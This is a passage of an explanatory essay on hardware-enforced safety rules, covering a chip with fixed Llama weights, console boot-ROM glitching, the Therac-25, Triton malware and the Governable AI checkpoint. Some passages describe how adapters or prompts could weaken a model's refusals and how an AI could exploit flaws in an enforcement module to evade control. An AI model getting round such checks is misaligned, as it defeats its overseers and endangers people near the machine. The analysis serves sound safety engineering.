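Since a simple circuit cannot understand "harm", one might try to hardcode something that can. The Canadian company Taalas has built a chip that comes close to this, though it was designed for speed and low cost. The chip, called the HC1, has the weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas stores the weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed at the factory by the pattern of the chip's layers. A single transistor stores a four-bit value and does the associated multiplication. By the company's own measurements, the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. The chipmaker AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas in August 2026 and had completed the purchase by November, as *AMD купила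 разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reported.

No software update can change these weights, so an owner cannot retrain them on the chip to remove the model's refusals, as people do with downloaded models. Switching to another model requires making new chips with two changed metal layers, which takes about two months. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* confirms that the HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B. The hardware therefore enforces well the useful rule that this chip runs only this model.

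But the model's behaviour is not fixed along with its weights. The chip also has rewritable memory, which holds the text the model is working on and, optionally, small sets of extra weights called low-rank adapters. Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's announcement of the chip, presents the adapters as a way to keep some flexibility. If *W* is a table of fixed weights and *x* the input to it, an adapter adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*:

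*output = Wx + B(Ax)*

Llama 3.1 8B uses some tables of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers each. A typical adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000 numbers to a table of that size. This can change the model's output considerably without changing the chip, and anyone who can load an adapter could probably use one to weaken the model's refusals.

A manufacturer could leave adapters out, but the output would still depend on the input, so a prompt that gets past the model's refusals on an ordinary chip might work on this one too. Safety tests of the original model don't fully apply to the chip, because Taalas rounded the weights to 3 or 6 bits, which Bajic acknowledges reduced the quality of the answers.

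An inspector can check the delivery robot's speed limit by measuring one resistor. If a hardwired model drove the robot, the inspector could confirm that all 8 billion weights matched the design and still not know whether some instruction or unusual camera image would make the robot drive at 12 mph.

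## Rules that cannot be rewritten, and faults that cannot be repaired

According to premise 3, software cannot rewrite what a machine's designers fixed in hardware. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, because a program cannot rearrange transistors. But manufacturers call several different things "immutable", and some of them protect a rule much better than others.

A "hardware-enforced" speed limit in a brochure could mean any of three things. The delivery robot's electrical limiter is a circuit and works without any program. Boot ROM is read-only code, but a processor has to carry out its instructions correctly at every start, and those instructions usually work on data from storage that people can alter. Signed firmware is immutable only to people who lack the maker's private key, so the maker can still replace it.

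Many of the rules in modern machines are stored in signed firmware and rely on boot ROM to keep unsigned firmware out. For these rules, premise 3 depends on whether a few kilobytes of read-only code work correctly every time the machine starts.

### From power button to driving program

When a computer is switched on, almost nothing in it works yet, including its main memory. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, mike_hearn, describes how Microsoft's Xbox One games console starts. The processor begins at a fixed address that leads to the boot ROM, which switches on the memory and reads the next piece of code, the bootloader, from rewritable storage.

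The boot ROM first needs a way to identify the right public key for checking signatures. If the chip's designer put the key in the ROM itself, every chip of that design would accept only software signed by the same maker. Many chips instead hold a hash of the key in fuses, tiny elements that an electric current alters permanently, so a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The robot's maker can then buy ordinary chips and burn in the hash of its own public key at the factory. Storing the hash also takes fewer fuses than storing the key. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, while a public key for RSA, a common signature method, has at least 2,048 in most current products.

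A typical start then goes as follows.

1. The boot ROM copies the bootloader into memory, together with a public key and a signature.
2. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses. An intruder who has signed the bootloader with a key of his own fails here, because his key has a different hash.
3. It hashes the bootloader and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.
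4. It compares the bootloader's version number with the minimum recorded in the fuses.
5. If everything matches, it runs the bootloader, which checks the next stage in a similar way, and so on up to the driving program with its 8 mph limit.

The boot ROM must check the same copy it will run. If it checked the file in storage and then read it a second time, somebody could swap the file in between.

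The version check provides rollback protection. After the robot installs version 2 of its firmware, which lowers the speed limit from 12 mph to 8 mph, it burns one fuse. From then on, the boot ROM rejects any firmware whose version number is too low for the count of burned fuses. Nobody can unburn a fuse, so version 1 will not start on that robot again. Nintendo's Switch console uses fuses this way.

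However, a chip has a limited number of fuses. One with 32 set aside for this purpose can retire old firmware 32 times, so makers tend to save them for updates that close a security hole. Fuses also make it harder to undo a bad update. If version 2 caused a brake fault, the maker could not return the fleet to version 1 and would have to sign the old code again under a new version number. And an owner who wants to keep driving at 12 mph can decline version 2, in which case no fuse burns.

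### Correct code, wrong result

Secure boot assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. On each tick of the processor's clock, signals start through a chain of transistors and must arrive before the next tick. Transistors switch more slowly when the voltage falls, so if it drops for an instant, some signals arrive late, and the processor may store a wrong number or skip an instruction. Attackers can cause such drops deliberately, a form of fault injection called voltage glitching. The timing must be extremely precise, because a difference of a nanosecond can turn a successful bypass into a crash, according to TechSpot.

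Suppose the signature check ends with the instruction "if the signature is invalid, stop". If the processor skips that instruction, it runs an unsigned bootloader. The ROM code is unchanged, and the same chip would reject the same bootloader at the next start if the power supply were steady. Formal verification of the ROM code would not prevent this, because it assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly.

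Skipping an instruction can also leave a protective circuit switched off. If a fault makes the robot's processor skip the step that locks the speed limit after the boot code has copied it into the motor circuit, the driving program can later write 12 over the 8. A better circuit would start at 0 mph and accept a new limit only while the processor was running code from the boot ROM. There would be no locking step to skip, and skipping the copying step would leave the robot standing still. (An attacker could still try to make the processor copy a wrong number, but that takes a more specific error.)

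Causing these faults normally takes tools and possession of the machine, so neither a remote intruder nor the AI model driving the robot can do it. But many processors let software adjust their supply voltage to save power, and a program that controlled this adjustment might be able to cause faults without anyone touching the machine. For premise 3 to hold, the designer therefore has to prevent the main software from controlling the voltage.

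### The Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. Nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse conference. Gaasedelen ignored the console's other layers of protection because "if we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything" (Pure Xbox, 2026). Microsoft can remotely patch the second boot stage and everything after it, as mike_hearn points out, so a flaw found there lasts only until the next update.

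The Xbox One was a hard target. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, the ROM holds about 64 kilobytes, of which only about 19 are executable code, and many people had reviewed it. The console checked two signatures made by different methods. A memory protection unit, a circuit that limits which parts of memory code may use, restricted the start-up code. Error-correcting codes protected the instructions sent to the processor, and Microsoft had disabled the outputs that engineers normally use to watch a chip start.

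Microsoft also knew about glitching, because attackers had used it on the previous console, the Xbox 360. The company added random delays to the start-up code so that an attacker could not easily tell which instruction was running. The code also kept a running hash of the steps it had completed, which would be wrong if a step were missing. The code never leaked, so somebody had to read it off the silicon with an electron microscope. mike_hearn claims that it contains no bugs. An outsider cannot know that, but Gaasedelen's attack did not depend on a bug.

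Gaasedelen restarted the console repeatedly, disturbing the processor's power supply each time. Two disturbances had to succeed during the same start. One made the processor skip the code that sets up the memory protection unit. The other made it malfunction while copying the next stage's data from storage, so that it ran instructions Gaasedelen had placed in that data. These instructions ran before the signature check, so the strength of the two signatures made no difference. Gaasedelen could then decrypt every later stage and run unsigned code at every level of the system.

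The attack works only on the original 2013 model and requires several modifications to the console's circuit board. XboxDynasty's *Xbox One*, a German news report, notes that Microsoft gave later models additional defences and describes them as unaffected. Kotaku's more cautious description, impenetrable "for now", seems fairer because a lack of published attacks is weaker evidence of security than a failed attempt by someone of Gaasedelen's skill.

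The Xbox One also went twelve years without a public break partly because attackers had little interest in it. The YouTuber Modern Vintage Gamer, cited by Kotaku, suggests that Microsoft reduced the motive for an attack in 2016, when it began letting customers install their own programs through a Developer Mode. Sony's PlayStation 4, released the same month as the Xbox One, had been jailbroken (freed from its maker's restrictions on software) by 2016. A safety rule that costs a machine's owner money every day might attract more effort to break it.

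*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Gaasedelen calls the attack unpatchable. This is true of the boot ROM, because Microsoft cannot change the silicon in consoles it has already sold. But the attack does not change the silicon either, so the attacker has to cause both faults again every time the console starts. A device fitted inside the console could do this automatically, though mike_hearn expects it might take a while each time. Microsoft can also still recognise a 2013 model when it connects to the company's servers.

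### Eleven days or 31,700 years

XboxDynasty reports a success rate of about one in a million attempts and says that some runs take days. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the attacker needs *1/p* attempts on average. If the equipment makes one attempt a second, a million attempts take 11.6 days. By the formula for random inspections, the attacker then has a 63 per cent chance of having succeeded, rising to 95 per cent after about 35 days. The equipment can run unattended, so even a very reliable check delays the attacker by only a few weeks.

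Now suppose that the designers add a second check and that the attacker has to defeat both during the same start. If each fault has a one-in-a-million chance and the two are independent, the combined chance is

*p² = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²*

and the average wait rises to a million million seconds, or about 31,700 years. No console or robot needs to last that long.

The calculation is right only if the attacker learns nothing from getting halfway. An attacker who can tell when the first fault has worked can adjust it until it works often, and then do the same with the second. For the Xbox One, Semiconductor Engineering reports that each fault succeeded about once in a hundred tries after tuning, which makes one in 10,000 for both together. At one attempt a second, that is an average wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes. The tuning itself took millions of runs, but those are a one-off cost. (XboxDynasty's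 rate is a hundred times lower, perhaps because it describes an earlier stage of the tuning.)

Designers therefore gain more from hiding partial success than from adding checks. Random delays are one way to hide it. If a vulnerable instruction can run at any of 1,000 equally likely moments, an attacker who has to guess the moment needs up to 1,000 times as many attempts. With a separate delay before each of the two faults, the factor is up to a million, which would turn the wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes into about 317 years. The Xbox One had random delays, but Gaasedelen could follow the start-up from outside through signals such as the chip's power consumption, so there was much less to guess.

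A different defence is to run the same code on two processor cores and stop the chip if their results ever differ. Carmakers already use such chips, called lockstep processors, to catch accidental errors. According to a reply to mike_hearn, Nintendo's Switch 2 uses them in its security hardware. Another reply suggests running the second core a few clock cycles behind the first, so that a disturbance hits the two cores at different instructions. The attacker would have to cause the same wrong result twice, at slightly different moments, which is harder though not impossible. The extra core costs little when the processor is as small as the one that runs a boot ROM.

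### Keys that Sony cannot replace

Secrets stored in silicon are as hard to change as code stored there. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* reported that on 31 December 2025 somebody published what appeared to be the boot-ROM keys of Sony's PlayStation 5. Because the keys are part of the processor, Sony can change them only by making new chips. Sony could recall existing consoles to replace the chips, but Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* calls this unlikely because of the cost.

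The evidence that the keys were genuine was thin. According to Maruccia's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys may be out in the wild*, BrutalSam_ posted about the keys on X and Shadzey1 corroborated the leak, both of them well-known figures among console hackers. Much of the press coverage relied on a blog post, The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which took the removal of BrutalSam_'s post as a sign that the keys were real. The removal is weak evidence, because a website may take down a post without checking its contents. Sony had made no statement when Tom's Hardware reported the leak as alleged. Trying the keys on an encrypted bootloader would be a better test, since a wrong key produces only noise.

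If the keys are genuine, people can use them to decrypt the PlayStation 5's bootloader and look for mistakes in it. The CyberSec Guru claims that an attacker could also use them to sign a modified bootloader that the console would accept. OpenNET's *Утечка BootROM-ключей Sony Playstation 5* repeats the claim, and Harper writes in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* that the console "has essentially been cracked".

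This claim probably comes from confusing two kinds of key. A console needs a secret key to decrypt its firmware, so anyone who extracts that key can read the firmware. Checking a signature requires no secret, so there is no reason to store the private signing key in the console. The claim could be true if Sony had used the same secret to approve and check firmware, but that would be a serious design error, and nobody has shown that Sony made it.

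Sony once lost control of its signing keys for the PlayStation 3. Each signature of the type it used gives an equation with two unknowns, the private key and a random number that should be new every time. Sony reused the same number, so two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns, which anyone can solve with school algebra. Hackers calculated the private keys and could sign their own software.

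An earlier case also suggests that decryption keys alone do not unlock a console. In November 2021 the hacking group fail0verflow said it had obtained PlayStation 5 root keys and could decrypt the firmware, as Schneier reported in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*. Four years later, hackers were still getting into the console mainly through flaws in its operating system and web browser.

That seems to have remained true after the second leak. In September 2026 hackers released a jailbreak called Relapse. *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that it worked on most firmware but not on version 14.00.00, which was then about two weeks old. A flaw that disappears with a firmware update is almost certainly in the replaceable software, not the boot ROM. Most consoles in shops still had vulnerable firmware, so Sony's repair did not yet protect them.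 *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by 20 October somebody had published a video of what looked like a successful attack on the newest firmware as well.

### Mistakes that last as long as the machine

A rule that cannot be rewritten withstands remote attack, but the manufacturer also cannot remotely correct its designers' mistakes. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw in the Nvidia chip inside the first Nintendo Switch that let hobbyists run Linux on the console. The flaw was in the boot ROM, so Nintendo could correct it in new consoles but not in those it had already sold. Similarly, if a batch of the delivery robot's limiters had the wrong resistor, they would allow 10 mph until a technician opened each robot to fix them.

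A design can also go out of date without containing a mistake. The two signature methods in the Xbox One, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are sound today, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both. A games console will probably be obsolete before then, but an industrial robot or a power-station controller may stay in service for thirty years. If its boot ROM can check only RSA signatures, no update can add a newer method.

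Some designers leave room for corrections by having the boot ROM look for small patches in spare fuses. This helps only if the maker can still burn those fuses after the sale, which means that anyone else who gains access to them can alter the start-up code. Spare public keys are less risky. The fuses can hold the hashes of several keys, with one more fuse per key to cancel it. If somebody steals the private key in use, the maker can cancel that key and sign with the next one, provided it has stored the private keys in different places. Spare keys do not help when an attacker has read secret keys out of the chip, because the same attack would probably reveal the spares too.

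Rules in replaceable firmware can be corrected only if the update route works. Video Games Chronicle's *Launch model Xbox One consoles with older firmware are reportedly failing* describes a test of three early consoles with software from 2017 and 2018. None could be updated over the internet or from a USB stick. Without the latest firmware they could not go online, and resetting one to its factory settings would have made it unusable. A robot that could not be updated would keep its old speed limit even if its maker had signed a better one. The update route also gives power to whoever holds the signing keys.

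Whether to fix a particular rule depends largely on how likely it is to need changing. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 robots and a workshop visit costs $200 per robot, so that changing a resistor in all of them costs $2 million. If there is a 50 per cent chance that some county will change its 8 mph limit during the robots' lifetime, fixing the limit at 8 mph has an expected cost of

*0.5 × $2,000,000 = $1,000,000*

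before counting the harm done by robots still waiting for the workshop. A fixed ceiling of 12 mph might have only a 2 per cent chance of needing a change, which brings the expected cost down to $40,000. The maker can set these sums against the damage an intruder could do by misusing the update route, which is much harder to estimate.

### A small fixed core

The obvious compromise is to fix only a small core and keep the changeable rules in signed firmware above it. Size matters because nobody can repair the core later. If each instruction has a probability *q* of containing a serious mistake, independently of the others, the chance that *n* instructions contain none is

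*(1 − q)ⁿ*

The 19 kilobytes of code in the Xbox One's boot ROM amount to perhaps 10,000 instructions at most. If *q* were one in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, that code would have about a 90 per cent chance of being free of serious mistakes, while a program of a million instructions would have a chance of about one in 22,000. Engineers can also review or formally verify a few thousand instructions far more thoroughly than a whole operating system.

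The Xbox One is good evidence for this approach. No one is known to have exploited a mistake in its core, and the one public attack on the core required physical access to each console. Microsoft could still repair everything above the core. This is a strong result for a machine whose likely attackers are remote intruders or its own AI model. It is less reassuring for a machine whose owner has a reason to attack it, because if the start-up code fails, so does every rule that depends on it.

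For that reason the core should contain more than start-up code. The robot's maker could build in an electrical limiter with a fixed ceiling of 12 mph and keep the 8 mph limit in signed firmware, which it can adjust for each county. Somebody who stole the signing key, or repeated Gaasedelen's kind of attack on the robot's processor, could then raise the speed only to 12 mph, where the robot has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy as at 8 mph. Without the limiter, if the motor could reach 20 mph, the same attack would allow 6.25 times as much energy as at 8 mph. However, the maker would have to open the robot and change the resistor to run it at 20 mph, which the law allows on the shoulder of an Arizona highway.

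## Safety interlocks that work without the controlling software

Premise 4 of the argument for hardcoding is that the machine can act only through the rule. This can be false even when the limiter works correctly. Suppose the delivery robot's electrical limiter cuts the motor's power with a relay, and the designers have added a second cable that bypasses the relay so that technicians can move a robot with a broken circuit board. Anyone who connects that cable can run the robot without a speed limit.

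An interlock is a device that blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. Some AI chip designs use one to block data, but on a machine that moves or irradiates, the interlock has to control an actuator (the motor, valve or beam that does the physical work). Premise 4 requires the interlock to be non-bypassable, meaning no other path leads to the actuator. The interlock should also be independent, meaning no single failure affects both it and the controller it restrains.

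Independence matters more than it may seem. Suppose the robot's driving program requests a dangerous speed once a year, and the limiter fails on one such request in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the robot goes too fast about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the limiter and the main processor share a power supply, and 5 per cent of the dangerous requests come from a voltage fault that also disables the limiter. The expected number of failures per year is then

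*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051*

or about one every 20 years. Buying a better limiter would barely help, because the shared power supply causes 98 per cent of these failures.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Feitelson's lecture slides count 11 machines in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how they gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Some died and others were seriously injured.

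The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. X-rays required about 100 times as much beam current, as well as a metal target and filter between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire while the turntable was in the wrong position.

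AECL's earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, and its protective circuits monitored the beam independently of the computer. For the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these functions into software. Switches still sensed the turntable's position, but they sent it to the computer, and the program determined whether the beam could fire. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) says the design therefore "relied on the controlling computer alone for safety". In its safety analysis, AECL had estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion.

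Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. Each time, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and one part of the program missed any correction made during that time. Another part registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, so the beam fired at X-ray strength with nothing in place to weaken it. The first patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Only a fast typist could trigger it, so it was hard to reproduce.

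The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. During set-up, the program repeatedly added 1 to a variable, and it skipped the check on the turntable whenever the variable was zero. The variable could hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator pressed a button at that moment, and the beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position.

Correcting the first fault would not have removed the second. But a circuit that blocked the strong beam unless the turntable was in the X-ray position would have prevented all three overdoses, even if its designer had known nothing about either fault. The Therac-20 provides good evidence for this. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, its software contained the same error that caused the deaths in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, students' unusual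 typing kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses, and the staff learned why only after the accidents in Tyler.

The interlocks also masked the error. As long as they kept it from causing harm, the software appeared to have a good safety record, which made it easier to trust the software without interlocks. An operator who relies on an interlock should therefore record each time it activates and find out why.

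AECL's first repair shows that a fault is hard to correct before anyone has identified it. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch and modified its machines. Leveson and Turner report that the machine in Yakima was modified in September and overdosed a woman in December. AECL eventually added hardware protection, including a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessively strong pulse.

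The case is limited as evidence. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. The accidents also involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents, according to Leveson and Turner, come from mistakes in the requirements, such as an overlooked situation. Even a hardware interlock would fail along with the software if it were built to the same mistaken requirements.

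### Cutting the power to a motor

An emergency stop button is the most familiar interlock of this kind. In the traditional hardwired version, a small current flows through the button's closed contacts and holds shut a relay that connects the motor to its power supply. Pressing the button interrupts the current, a spring opens the relay, and the motor loses power. A broken wire has the same effect, so this common fault stops the machine instead of leaving it unprotected. A relay can also weld shut, so designers often use two in series and block a restart if either has failed to open. The controller may receive a signal that the button was pressed, but the stop does not depend on the controller's response.

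A heavy machine sometimes stops faster if its motor brakes it under control before the power is cut. Engineers call this a category 1 stop, while cutting the power immediately is a category 0 stop. The braking depends on electronics that might be faulty, so the designer can add a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, half a second, regardless of what those electronics are doing.

Many modern motor drives (the electronics that supply a motor) have a function called safe torque off. A typical drive turns the motor by switching six transistors on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that produces a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off disables the small circuits that turn the transistors on, usually by cutting power to those circuits. The drive's processor can keep calculating the pattern, but the pattern no longer reaches the transistors. A transistor that fails and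 conducts permanently cannot produce the pattern by itself. Even two such failures would typically make the motor jerk through part of a turn and stop.

This function is a good example of non-bypassability because every command to turn the motor has to pass through the circuits it disables. But it removes only the motor's turning force. A delivery robot travelling at 8 mph on level pavement would roll about another 33 metres if its gears turned freely and rolling resistance were 2 per cent of its weight. A robot arm holding a heavy part could fall. Such machines also need brakes, preferably ones that a spring applies and electricity holds open, so that a power failure engages them.

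### What the robot standard requires

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, specifies how reliable each safety function must be. Its 2011 edition required roughly the same reliability for all of them. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition lists the functions separately and gives each a default level, but designers can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

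| Safety function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazards that a protective device, such as a gate switch, guards against | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keep the robot at or below 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

PL (performance level) and SIL (safety integrity level) are two scales of reliability. At PL d, the function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. PL c allows up to about three times that rate. The emergency stop has a lower level because it is a backup that works only if somebody reaches the button, while a protective stop is often what keeps a person from being hit.

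The speed limit matters because a robot can't stop instantly. If it takes half a second to react and stop, an arm moving at 250 mm/s can travel at most 12.5 cm in that time, while one moving at 2 m/s could travel up to a metre.

*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the control-system maker KEBA, gives one of the permitted rates as 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation. A thousand robots running continuously would have nearly four a year, though such a failure injures someone only if the robot needs the safety function before a technician finds the fault. These rates describe random failures of parts. Nobody can give a similar rate for attacks, because an attacker chooses when and where to strike.

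The standard does not insist on hardwiring. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists mechanical, electromechanical and software-based ways to limit a robot's movement. The 2025 edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, as far as they affect safety. Nor is every bypass a mistake, since Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has sections on overriding and muting protective devices. Muting suspends a device automatically for a short time, for instance to let a pallet pass through a light barrier that would stop the robot if a person crossed it. An engineer who tests premise 4 has to include these permitted bypasses. (Part 1 excludes service robots in places open to the public, so the sidewalk delivery robot falls outside it.)

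### An attack on the safety controllers

Refineries and chemical plants often use safety controllers, which are computers that shut down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. They work separately from the computers that run the plant. In 2017 attackers installed malware called Triton, or Trisis, on a safety controller at a refinery in the Middle East. Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* reports that earlier accounts had identified the refinery as Petro Rabigh in Saudi Arabia.

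The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes charges against a programmer at an institute linked to Russia's defence ministry. The department alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to disable the safety system while the plant seemed to be running normally, which would have allowed them to damage the plant and injure people nearby. Prosecutors would have to prove these allegations in court.

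The controller, a Tricon made by Schneider Electric, was well protected against accidents. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by an industrial security company, explains that it has three processors, which run the same program and vote on every output. If each processor independently makes a particular error with probability *p*, the chance that at least two make it is

*3p²(1 − p) + p³*

If three processors each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of giving a wrong answer, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. Majority voting does not protect against a malicious program that runs on all three processors, because they will all give the same wrong answer.

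The Tricon also has a physical key switch. The controller accepts changes to its program when the key is in the program position and should reject them when it is in the run position. Dragos found that somebody had left the key in the program position while the plant was operating. Schneider Electric confirmed that the attack required this position, according to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*. Turning the key to the run position would have been free and would probably have prevented the installation.

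But *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that once Triton was installed, it carried out the attackers' commands whatever the position of the key. The switch evidently did not disconnect anything these commands needed. Its protection depended on firmware, which Triton had altered. A switch that physically disconnected the programming computer would have given stronger protection, but engineers would then have needed a separate connection to get readings from the safety controller.

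Dragos initially wrote that Triton did not exploit any inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products. Schneider later said the attack had used a previously unknown flaw, and CISA's analysis also describes one. A safety controller can therefore meet a strict reliability standard and still contain a fault that only an attacker would trigger.

No one has reported physical damage to the plant. According to the indictment, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system responded with two automatic emergency shutdowns. Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* reports that the controller detected an anomaly and brought the plant to a safe state. The protection against accidents worked here because the attackers had made a mistake. CISA's analysts corrected known bugs in the malware and confirmed that it could then run code of their choice on a controller.

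The refinery's safety controllers were separate computers, but Dragos notes that many plants connect the safety and control systems to the same network to save money on wiring and support. This gives an intruder in one system a route to the other. A firewall that lets readings out but no changes in would close that route, though an engineer would then have to go to the safety workstation in person to change the program. Signing the programs offers only limited protection, according to CISA, because the certificates are stored on the programming workstation, where an intruder could use them.

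A spring-loaded relief valve would have been outside Triton's reach altogether. The pressure *P* pushes on a disc of area *A*, and the valve opens when

*P × A > F*

where *F* is the force of the spring. To open at 10 bar with a disc of 10 square centimetres, the spring must push with 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100 kg mass. The valve has no program to replace. It also responds only to pressure, whereas a safety controller can combine temperatures, flows and the positions of many valves.

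### A checkpoint between an AI and its machine

In the Governable AI framework of Wang and colleagues, a separate controller runs a program called the rule enforcement module, which checks an AI's commands against signed rules. The framework assumes that the AI has unlimited intelligence and is actively seeking a catastrophe. If an AI driving a car commands a sharper turn than the rules allow at the car's current speed, the module substitutes the sharpest permitted turn. It can also reject the command and request another.

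Traffic specialists could write the rules without knowing how to program, and a government body could approve them with a digital signature. Signing takes place on an isolated computer that stays switched off between uses, and the private key never leaves a chip inside a USB device. The framework can also require several people to sign, such as a majority of a parliament.

Wang and colleagues offer a formal proof that the AI cannot break this arrangement. The first half uses digital signatures to show that the controller has loaded the right module and the right rules. For the second half, let *A(s)* be the set of acceptable commands when the machine is in state *s*, and let *R(c, q, s)* be the command the module should send when the AI requests *c* under rules *q*. Their assumption that people can write adequate rules then becomes

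*R(c, q, s) ∈ A(s) for every c and s*

They also assume that the module calculates *R* correctly. It follows that every command the module sends is acceptable.

The conclusion does follow, but the assumptions contain most of the difficulty. A car travelling at 100 km/h with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop. If it is 40 metres from a wall and has no room to turn, no command is acceptable, because even full braking ends in a crash. The rules therefore have to act earlier, for example by keeping the speed below

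*√(2ad)*

where *a* is the deceleration and *d* the distance to the wall. At 40 metres this gives 91 km/h. Such a rule is possible, but somebody has to think of it, and it depends on measuring the distance correctly. Blocking a command is not always safe either, since a car that receives no commands keeps moving.

A signature checked at loading shows that the controller has loaded the code its developers signed, but that code may still contain a fault that an attacker can exploit while it runs. An AI that found such a fault could take control of the running module by sending an unusual command, without changing the signed file. Triton similarly altered the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory.

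Wang and colleagues would answer that the module is simple enough to test exhaustively and verify formally. This is plausible for a small module with a limited range of inputs. But their prototype also relies on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, to stop other programs from accessing the actuators. They argue that a trusted platform module protects the operating system, but the chip does not remove bugs from the original code. A small, formally verified operating system would be a better defense against an attacker with unlimited intelligence.

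Wang and colleagues claim that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break their proposed cryptography only by trying every possible key. This is not true of RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, both among the methods they suggest, because a large enough quantum computer could break them without trying every key.

In tests of the module, the language model GPT-4o-mini planned routes across small square maps with passable and impassable areas. There were ten generated maps of each size, and each map was tested ten times.

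| Map | AI alone | AI with module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

Whenever the AI chose a move that would leave the road, the module rejected it and prompted the AI to try again. A program that chose moves at random would also stay on the road with this module, and with unlimited attempts it would almost certainly reach the destination if a route existed. The perfect score therefore shows that the checks work for an easy rule and a complete map, but it is weak evidence that they would work for driving, where the map is never complete.

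Wang and colleagues also altered the module and the rule file, and the system refused to load either. When a program standing in for a malicious AI tried to open the connection to the actuators directly, Linux blocked it. These tests confirm that the ordinary access controls work, but none involved a capable attacker looking for a flaw in the module or in Linux, which is the threat the framework is meant to withstand.

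### When the interlock is a program

Modern hardware protection frequently contains software, even though the Therac-25 is often used as an argument for hardware. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. There are good reasons to use software in an interlock, provided it is not the software that runs the machine.

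One reason is that a program can judge more complicated conditions. IBF Solutions lists speed and separation monitoring among the ways a robot can share a workspace with people. The robot may move fast when nobody is near, but has to slow down as a person approaches. If the person walks at speed *h*, the robot moves at speed *v*, and stopping takes time *T*, a cautious minimum distance is

*(h + v) × T*

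For a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a stopping time of half a second, the required distance is 1.8 metres when the robot moves at 2 m/s, but about 0.9 metres when it moves at 0.25 m/s. A simple switch with one fixed distance would always have to use the larger figure, so it would sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily, which gives operators a reason to disable it.

A program can also test its own equipment. A relay may weld shut and remain that way for months before anyone needs it to open. If an interlock develops dangerous faults at a rate *λ* and somebody tests it at intervals of *T*, the chance that it is faulty when needed is roughly

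*λT / 2*

With one dangerous fault per 100 years and a yearly test, the chance is 0.5 per cent. If an hourly automatic test found 90 per cent of the faults and the yearly test found the rest, the chance would fall to about 0.05 per cent. Running the automatic test more often would hardly reduce it further, because almost all the remaining risk comes from faults that test cannot detect.

Self-tests are much weaker against an attacker. The Tricon checked the firmware in its working memory against the stored original, but CISA found that Triton also altered this check. When a computer tests itself, an intruder on that computer can falsify the result.

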